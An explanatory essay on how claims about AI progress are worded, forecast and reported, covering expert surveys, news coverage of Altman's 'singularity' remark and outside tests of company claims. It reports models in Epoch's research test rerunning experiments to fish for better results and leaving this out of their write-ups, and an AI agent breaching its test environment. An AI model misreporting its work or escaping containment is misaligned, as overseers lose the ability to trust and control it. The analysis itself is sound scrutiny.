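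Human-like language made almost no difference to the choices of 954 participants. They picked the product with the human-like description in 51.0% of 4,985 choices about which they would trust for themselves, and in 50.9% of 4,968 choices about which would give better output. With so many choices, an average preference much above 52% would probably have shown up. The result is more credible because Inie and colleagues had no reason to want it, since they think there are few good arguments for describing software in human terms.

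In the first of two rounds of an experiment by Inie and colleagues, people preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but plain descriptions of drones. Only the preference for human-like descriptions of personal assistants appeared again in the second round, which changed the type of human-like language used for each product. Five of the 32 comparisons between product pairs were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two, so the wording may have a real effect, but one that depends more on the product than on the verbs.

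This doesn't show that human-like language is harmless. Participants had to choose one product in each pair, and many wrote that they trusted neither and had picked the lesser evil. Inie and colleagues also asked about trust, not about what people thought the products could do. Someone could trust a drone less because they believe it really decides things.

### Expert forecasts depend on the question

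The most striking effects of wording appear among experts. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and randomly assigned them different versions of several questions (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One group estimated when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another group estimated the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

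The two milestones are almost the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do a surgeon's whole job, or come close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Two earlier surveys found the same pattern. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents.

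| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In the 14 months between the last two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. In the latest survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a forecast date 69 years later than the one for tasks.

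Grace and colleagues warn that the definition may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, participants also estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thought of a job that machines would take over late. Going through specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some participants may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

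Another comparison in the same survey isolates the effect of wording better because the milestone stayed the same. Half the participants named the year by which they gave machines a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching it. The other half gave the probability that machines would reach it within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the milestone about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so the 2047 date gives equal weight to both.

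The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year the average curve reaches 50%, not the date the typical researcher gave. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that using medians instead would change the result considerably, but expresses very little confidence that this would be an improvement. It also suggests reporting a single result for automating "all tasks or occupations", which would simplify the headline but hide the gap between the two.

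Wording affects estimates of danger too. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

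Grace and colleagues also describe a study by Karger and others in which two ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI produced answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples. Researchers with more mathematical training might be less affected, but readers can learn very little from a poll that reports the public's "probability of doom" without the exact question.

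### Newer forecasts

The dates from 2023 show what researchers believed before most of them had used an AI agent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. The effect of wording is still relevant, however, because newer forecasts still use different definitions.

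In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A footnote in the same post describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance", which is a stricter standard.

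The 2050 date is also conditional. Experts first estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave a date assuming this would happen. Without that assumption, AGI becomes more likely than not at a later date, about 2057 by a rough calculation from the experts' medians, which put the 75% point at 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore leaves out both the definition and the one-in-five chance that the panel won't agree this century.

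AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a much earlier median than 2050. Participants in its previous survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these participants, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect this milestone by 2040 and think it might have terrible consequences. The 20-year difference can't be attributed to wording alone, because the forecasters differed as well as the definition, and they weren't assigned to groups at random.

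In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition is useful because it describes a choice a company could face. The post's full title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", while the text forecasts that the researcher "will likely arrive" that year if nobody deliberately slows progress much. Both are hedged, but the title omits the condition and names a different event, since AI could replace human researchers without causing an intelligence explosion.

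Nine days later, Croxton (2026) wrote in the title of *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A reader who saw both that headline and the 2050 date could reasonably conclude that experts disagree by more than two decades. They do disagree, but some of the difference depends on whether the question was about a commercial product, an automated researcher or a mind far beyond any person's.

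A quoted timeline should include the milestone, the probability, the survey date and who was surveyed. "AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047" is longer than "AI will overtake us by 2047", but someone could check it.

### Terms that nobody has tested on readers

Polls show that many people are worried about AI, but they don't show what people think AI terms mean. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) describes a poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone could give either answer without having heard of superintelligence. The YouGov poll on the new federal name asked people which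 term they thought was better, but their answers don't show what they thought the terms meant.

Langer and colleagues asked participants to explain "artificial intelligence" and the other labels in their own words, but left the answers out of their paper. Any national poll could cheaply add a similar question about "AGI" or "singularity".

The experiments so far support only cautious guesses about how readers understand AI companies' terms. "Recursive self-improvement" resembles the jargon that Bullock and colleagues tested, so it probably makes a text feel harder and puts some readers off. "Takeoff" is a familiar word, so people may read it easily and picture a plane leaving the ground without noticing that they don't know what has started or how fast it is going. "Event horizon" could have either effect, depending on whether the reader knows the term from physics.

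In the expert surveys, specialists who were given written definitions still gave dates decades apart when the question changed slightly. A reader who hears that the singularity is near, with no definition, has even less to go on, and two readers who both believe the statement may expect very different things.

Grace and colleagues also asked about a takeoff in plain words. They described an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was about an even chance, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. When they asked for the chance of explosive progress within two years after machines could do every task, the median was only 20%. The headline "researchers expect a takeoff" would hide this difference, which matters to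 anyone estimating how much time there would be to react.

A simple experiment could test how readers understand Altman's July remark that we are in the singularity. One group would read a short news item quoting the remark, a second would read the same item with a definition added to the sentence, and a third would read a plain statement of what he meant. Researchers would then ask everyone whether the event had already happened, whether AI could now improve itself without people, and what would show that Altman was wrong. They would need about 400 readers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

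To test for glosslighting, researchers would also need to ask OpenAI beforehand which version of the claim it was prepared to defend. They could then count how many readers came away believing a stronger version.

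## How news coverage handles these claims

Researchers have studied what news stories about AI contain, but nobody has tested how readers understand a story that quotes Altman on the singularity. The researchers record who gets quoted, which events prompt the coverage, and whether its tone is hopeful or worried. They agree that AI companies supply much of the material, but disagree about whether the resulting stories flatter the companies.

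### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) covers eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. The Reuters Institute, a center for journalism research at Oxford, announced the results in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to brain preservation, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

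Two accounts of the study report its 33% figure differently. According to the announcement, 33% of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2024 review of the research, gives 33% as the share of unique sources who came from industry. An executive who talks to ten reporters is one unique source but could be the basis of ten articles, so the two measures may differ a lot. Nielsen co-wrote the study, and its abstract also refers to the share of sources, so his version is probably right. In both versions, industry's share is nearly twice that of universities.

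Nielsen concludes that AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value. He cites a Canadian team who found "very few critical voices" in that country's established media, which mostly covered AI as a business story. He also cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, most of which found "largely positive evaluations" of the technology. Most of these studies predate the surge of coverage that followed ChatGPT. Nielsen grants that some outlets prefer stories about killer robots, and that many technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage.

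Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked for commercial technology companies. Only 6% came from civil society organizations, according to Barakat's *Selective Perspectives*. Several Times articles also called company employees "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which suggests that the real experts are inside the companies.

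The two studies counted different things in different countries, so the 67% doesn't show that the industry's share doubled after 2018. The figure also lacks a baseline. Articles about aircraft makers presumably quote a lot of people who work for aircraft makers, and nobody has shown that AI coverage is worse. The sample included a report that a court had dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that studies online hate. In a story like that, the company appears because it is the subject of the news, not to vouch for what AI can do.

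Barakat also criticizes the newspaper's vocabulary. "Chatbot" occurred 180 times in the sample, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" occurred fewer than 20 times, which she sees as a sign of loose definitions. But most readers know what a chatbot is, and the experiments on jargon suggest that they would find the technical terms harder to understand. A better objection is that "chatbot" describes only one use of the technology. Someone who thinks of AI as a program that answers questions will not expect an agent that works alone for hours.

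### Worried stories can also come from industry

A more recent study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), seems to contradict the picture of uncritical coverage. It used two language models to write the moral of each of 8,924 news stories about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. (The abstract's total of 12,924 includes 4,000 comparison stories on other subjects.) Morals from North American stories stood out for words such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and were less likely than the others to mention "progress" or "collaboration".

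Piper and Pearman estimate that about 33% of stories about AI in American and Canadian newspapers were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But a higher share of the North American stories about other subjects, about 41%, were negative.

In the study, North American stories carried a cautionary moral more often than stories from other regions, by 15.1 percentage points. The gap fell to 5.0 points after adjustment for how negative each story was. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because a warning about AI will usually make a story count as negative. The comparison with other news is better evidence that the caution is mostly a regional habit.

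A cautionary story can still depend on industry sources. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also quotes another chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the government to be able to "block deployment of unsafe technology". A study of tone would count this story as cautionary and a study of sources would count it as relying on industry, so Nielsen's conclusion and Piper and Pearman's results are compatible. Together they suggest that readers get many of their warnings about AI from the people who build it.

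### What these counts can't show

Researchers use coding, the sorting of articles or statements into categories, to establish who gets space in the news and in what tone. This method can't show whether a claim was true or whether the reporter tried to find out. In a simple count of sources, a quotation that the reporter refutes in the next sentence has the same weight as one that nobody answers.

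It is also not known how coverage affects readers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites European surveys that link differences in media framing to differences in opinion. The influence could run either way, since people choose newspapers that suit what they already think. The same review describes a study that found almost no mention of risks in Chinese state-aligned media, so what counts as balanced coverage depends heavily on which media the researcher studies.

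Using language models to code the articles adds another uncertainty. Human checkers judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' rankings of the most common keywords agreed only weakly to moderately. Piper and Pearman's broad split between caution and innovation is therefore more trustworthy than any single word on their lists. The newest articles they studied date from September 2024, so none of them covers Altman's statements about the event horizon and the singularity.

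### From witnesses to senators

Lawmakers hear this language directly as well as through the news. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Its thematic analysis identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators accepted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building American values into it.

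In the clearest example, curing cancer was presented as a future possibility at one hearing and as a use of AI at the next. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help with problems like climate change and curing cancer, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as the first example. He may not have got this from Altman, since people had been linking AI and cancer research for years.

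Leach's evidence that senators borrowed the idea of inevitability is weaker. She quotes William Dally of the chip company Nvidia, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The genie is a cliché that anyone might use, and it means roughly the same as the loosest reading of "past the event horizon".

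The idea mattered more when Blumenthal applied it to policy. He said of experts' calls to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Because he chaired the subcommittee considering what the law should be, his prediction, unlike a bystander's, helped to make the outcome happen. He also thought "superhuman AI" might be only "a couple of years away", which makes his reluctance to consider slowing it down harder to understand.

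Leach chose her examples to illustrate the three ideas and did not count how often each came up. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the witness list. She writes that ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, were industry representatives, but there were 21 witnesses, which would make the share 48%. In her appendix, she also labels Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent critics of how the industry operates, as partly "Tech Industry".

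The largest number in Leach's paper came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed a call for a pause. He put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market and notes that Russell did not explain his evidence at the hearing. People who fear AGI have as much reason as its builders to describe it as enormously powerful.

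### "CEO said a thing"

In *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, Karl Bode, who used to cover the telecom industry, uses the title phrase for news stories that repeat a business leader's claims without context, correction or challenge. Under his four mock rules for these stories, the reporter must never dispute the claim, mention the executive's earlier predictions, quote an independent expert, or later tell readers whether the claim came true.

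Bode's examples include a TechRadar headline that has Altman predicting "Artificial Superintelligence (AGI)" within the year, as if the two terms meant the same thing. The rules are useful because anyone can check an article against them, but Bode hasn't done this systematically. He picks headlines that suit his argument, and a headline doesn't show whether the article quotes a critic.

He names Business Insider, Fortune and Forbes as obviously worse than other outlets, but *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Its sample includes 7,983 articles from American outlets about AI's negative impacts, and those three published the most, together almost a quarter of the total. They may publish more about AI of every kind, so this doesn't disprove his claim, but they evidently do more than print good news from executives.

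Reporters also have reasons for quoting such statements. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, notes that prominent people in AI have told the public that their product will put most people out of work. Asking about comments like that is a large part of a journalist's job. The beliefs of OpenAI's head affect what the company does, so they are news even when they are wrong.

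Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, blames speed, because companies release products faster than newsrooms can investigate them and a story published a day late may have no audience. She thinks follow-up suffers most, because it takes months to learn whether a product worked and whether anyone adopted it, and by then reporters have moved on. Brennen adds that news organizations have cut their specialist science and technology staff, who would be the quickest to spot a weak claim.

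These reasons excuse some of Bode's four omissions better than others. A reporter with an hour to write may not reach an independent expert, but can take a few minutes to look up what the executive said last year. Warzel's point is a good argument for asking executives about their predictions, and equally for asking what their words mean. Few people seem to have asked for definitions. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knows, he is the only person who has asked the chief executives to define the term.

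### One remark, several claims

Altman's statement that we are "now, like, in the singularity" came out in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. He didn't define the term in the remarks that news outlets quoted, and nobody asked him to, so each writer supplied a definition.

| Source | What "singularity" means | Was it true in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, which sets off rapid progress that people may struggle to control | Partly; AI helped with AI research, but people directed it |
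| Quiroz-Gutierrez, in Fortune | AI surpasses people | Only at some tasks |
| Axios | Machines begin to speed up their own evolution | Arguably yes |
| The Week | People can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself | Depends on which people have to keep up |
| Riemer and Peter | AI exceeds human intelligence and improves itself too fast for people to predict or control | No |

Someone who read only Axios could fairly conclude that Altman had a point, while someone who read only Riemer and Peter would think he was talking nonsense, because they define the same word differently. Each definition also calls for different evidence. Checking Fortune's version would require comparing AI with people on a range of tasks, while checking Axios's would require knowing how much AI speeds up work inside the labs.

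Two of the outlets made the problem worse by merging their own definition with Altman's claim. ABC's first sentence says he claimed that AI has reached a threshold "in which the technology can improve itself", but he does not mention self-improvement in the remarks ABC quotes. The Week reported that he believes we have reached "an inflection point", but in the same interview Altman described a smooth exponential, which has no inflection point. Readers of either article would reasonably think that this was what he meant.

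Quiroz-Gutierrez opens with Altman announcing that the moment when AI surpasses humans has arrived, but later in the same article puts humanity "on the cusp" of the era when technology will exceed human abilities. Altman's own wording shifted in the same way between "in" and "on the eve of" from July to December. For the December remark, Sanders used another definition, in which AI advances so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension". That is a much higher bar than the one Axios set in August.

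The coverage was better, by Bode's rules, than he would predict. Fortune put an outside expert's objection in its headline and reminded readers of Altman's 2025 essay. The Week's round-up shows that the other two outlets on Bode's list also published qualified views. Business Insider carried Nick Bostrom's cautious view of current systems, and in Forbes, the technology executive Robert Szczerba found "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control".

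ABC attributed the claim to Altman and mentioned that critics worry about AI, but it quoted no independent expert on whether the claim was true and did not mention that he had said something similar a year earlier. Axios directly challenged the claim by stating that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. However, everyone it quoted by name works in the industry, including Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the source of its "reality check".

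### Fixed weights and missing ladders

The critics' arguments need checking too. Riemer and Peter point out that a model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed until the next training run, so even the model that carried out the July breach learned nothing from it. They conclude that today's AI can't make itself smarter.

This is a good argument against a machine that rewrites its own mind as it runs, but it does not apply to I. J. Good's version, in which each better machine is a new machine. A model with frozen weights could design its successor, write the training code and generate the training data. If the successor did the same, this would be the process Good had in mind.

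Riemer and Peter concede that models already generate training data, adjust prompts and write the software that surrounds other models, but reply that all these improvements happen inside a loop that people start. This is a much better argument than the one about weights, and the facts supported it that summer, when people still directed the research.

But their reply describes how labs worked in 2026, and some labs are trying to change that. Axios reports that Jeff Dean was leaving his job as Google's chief scientist to found Discovery Loop with several top researchers. The company aims eventually to automate machine-learning research, and plans to use its system first on its own AI designs. Richard Socher's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for self-improving AI. If a person pressed a button and the system then produced three generations of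 better models unaided, the loop would still be "human-initiated", so the phrase needs a stricter definition before it can serve as a test.

Their second argument is that AI can't "surpass" human intelligence because there is no single scale on which to rank the two. They write that AI already drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but is hopeless at some things any child can do. This is a strong objection to Fortune's definition, which treats surpassing people as one event. It also counts against the line in Altman's 2025 essay that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already "more powerful than any human who has ever lived". He then discusses how many people rely on ChatGPT, which measures its reach rather than its intelligence.

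Good's definition also survives this argument, because he required a machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, and such a machine would be ahead however those activities were weighted. An AI that was better than people at designing AI could set off a runaway even if it were poor at everything else. Without a single scale of intelligence, it is hard to say when AI in general has overtaken people, but progress at one kind of work can still be measured.

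Riemer and Peter also object to news coverage that calls an AI agent "rogue", because the term shifts blame to the technology from the engineers who failed to contain it. The Week summarized their article and, in the same paragraph, wrote that the agent "went rogue".

### Goals, control and a list of ten tasks

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consulting firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune that the singularity would require two things. People would have to lose control of an AI that had escaped its test environment, and the AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Jackson said the second "didn't happen at all", because the models were trying to complete a task that people had given them.

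He was right about the breach, but Altman doesn't cite it as proof in any of the remarks Fortune quotes. Quiroz-Gutierrez made the connection himself, writing that it was "easy to see why" Altman might have a point, and then found an expert to reject it. The timing encouraged this, and much of the coverage treated a remark about the pace of progress as one about machines escaping.

Jackson also requires an AI to have goals of its own, which Good did not. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, so he clearly thought an obedient machine could start an intelligence explosion. An AI that designs a better AI because its owner asked it to could do so without having goals of its own in Jackson's sense. The same reply applies to Riemer and Peter's point that models hold no goals of their own. Independent goals still matter a great deal for safety.

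Marcus tests five definitions instead of choosing one. People can still switch AI off, so progress has not accelerated beyond human control. No age of abundance has arrived. He summarizes Ray Kurzweil's idea as people merging with computers, which has not happened. The future has not become impossible to foresee. AI also falls far short of the machine Good described, which would surpass every person at everything. For this last test, he uses a bet he made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do "no more than two".

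This is the best method any of the critics used, because if a claim fails on every reasonable reading, it doesn't matter which one the speaker intended. The list of ten is especially valuable because Marcus fixed it in advance. But he kept the score himself, and his count predates GPT-6 Astra, so someone should repeat it.

One of the two weaker points in his argument is about control. Marcus writes that greed is the main reason we don't shut AI off, which is close to Vinge's argument that competition would keep progress going even if everyone feared the result. People only partly control a process if they could stop it but their incentives keep them from doing so.

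Marcus also leaves out the reading most favorable to Altman. He quotes Good's remark about machines that design better machines, but he tests only whether AI surpasses every human expert, not how far AI was already speeding up AI research. That speedup is the definition Axios used, and ABC's is close to it.

Marcus also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This is evidence against exaggerated claims about jobs, but no definition of the singularity includes headcount. The Week nevertheless included the rehiring in its summary of his article and left out the ten tasks, the part of his case that readers could check most easily.

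Another possible criticism of Altman, that he changed the definition, is only partly fair. He applies Kurzweil's word for a sudden break to years that feel ordinary, but Kurzweil had also described a period. Marcus's complaint about Altman's 2025 essay is more accurate. He calls it "self-contradictory" and notes that it never defines the term. Altman expects the 2030s to be much like the present "in the most important ways" and "wildly different" in others that are still very important. Both statements could be true, but together they rule out very little, so a critic has to decide what he meant before trying to prove him wrong.

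## Checking capability claims against tests and documents

Altman's critics in July 2026 argued mostly about what "singularity" means. People can check the plainer claim behind the word, that AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. That fall, Google, Anthropic and several outside groups published evidence about this claim, some of which seems to conflict.

### Google's safety report and its executives

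The easiest check is to compare what a company publishes with what its executives tell reporters. In October 2026, Google DeepMind released a model called Gemini 4 Argon with a 217-page safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

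According to safety report figures in the same article, AI now writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79% of changes were mostly AI's work and still needed human help.

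Both statements can be true if Kavukcuoglu meant a low level of recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Kavukcuoglu described AI helping researchers to design models, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next version, and that he did not claim the loop runs by itself. AI could do all of that without changing the overall pace if the people steering it are still the slowest part of the process.

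AI could also be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. Suppose the easy ideas had run out and progress would have slowed by a third without AI, but AI's help made up the difference. Google could then correctly report no acceleration, and Kavukcuoglu could also be right that much of the year's progress depended on AI.

The two sources' explanations for the gains are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google reported that Argon scored above the trend on its internal capabilities index, and attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu may have been thinking of the three models that followed Argon by November 18, or of the faster launch schedule. But those models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the four launches in five weeks were not each an advance in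 ability.

Faster research at Google between the report and the interview might also explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar claim in the same week as the report. In a discussion that Google shared on October 14, he said the company was starting on the self-improvement loop, with researchers and models working together on the next version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发*, 2026).

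Google has reasons to be modest in its safety report and bold in interviews. If it reported that AI was speeding up AI research, people would ask whether its safeguards were adequate. Interviews reach investors, who want to know what they will get for the nearly $205 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The safety report deserves more weight because it contains a specific finding that Google may have to defend to a regulator. A reporter who interviews Kavukcuoglu should ask how much longer Gemini 4 would have taken without AI, and why Google reported no significant speedup in the safety report.

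If the report is right, it also shows that the share of AI-written code reveals little about the pace of research, because the share at Google tripled without research accelerating significantly. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025, before it reached 75%.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

Google measured its own progress, so an outside test is better evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI built to find out whether AI can make a research discovery unaided. The test used a recent paper by human researchers that the models had not seen. That paper introduced SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

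Epoch told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 AI chip-hours and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared each model's gain with the gain from SDPO.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

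Anyone who relied only on the models' own write-ups would have believed that both models had succeeded. Both had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, though it had described them in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

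Newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did better, but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Since these models fell short even with the method known to them, a lack of good ideas was not their only problem.

The test covers only one technique, and the comparison is harsh because SDPO is a published success, while most research projects fail. Nobody gave human researchers the same 3,000 chip-hours to see how many matched it, so Sol's 15% does not mean that it is 15% as good as a researcher. The result is still evidence against any claim that AI could already replace a lab's researchers in the fall of 2026.

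### Claude Mythos Preview and the skeptics

Outside tests can also show that a company's claim was right. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organizations would get access, to help them secure important software. Many people doubted this. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one early reaction that the claim "smells overhyped to me", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the launch a marketing stunt.

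Within about two months, there was enough evidence to test the claim, and the skeptics were wrong about its most important part. Their suspicion was still reasonable, because announcing a product too dangerous to sell can bring a company free publicity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a "step up" over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

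Epoch found two reasons why people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had since given its partners a much stronger one. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models got nearly perfect scores, so the results couldn't show which was better. On one of AISI's harder simulations, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

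Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws, which is a separate skill from exploiting them. The skeptics had a better case against this claim. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the project, so people were also searching much harder. To separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and code.

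The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that much of the internet uses, had already run other AI tools on their code, so their results allow a rough version of that comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in judging which ones were real and serious.

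AISI's test was also limited because, as Quinn of the technology news site DIGIT points out, it could not establish whether Mythos Preview could seriously attack well-defended systems. By June, there was good evidence that the model could exploit flaws far better than its predecessors, but not that it could break into anything.

The skeptics mistakenly treated missing evidence as evidence of exaggeration. They could have said which result would change their minds, such as a clear lead on an exploit test that no model had yet mastered, and they would have known by June whether it had happened.

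### Tasks that a computer can grade

The type of task probably explains why one claim held up and the other did not. A computer can instantly check whether an exploit works, which lets a company train a model on huge numbers of attempts. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the models that failed Epoch's invention test came out after Mythos Preview.

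New results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fit this explanation. METR is known for charting the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length had been doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the latest update, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

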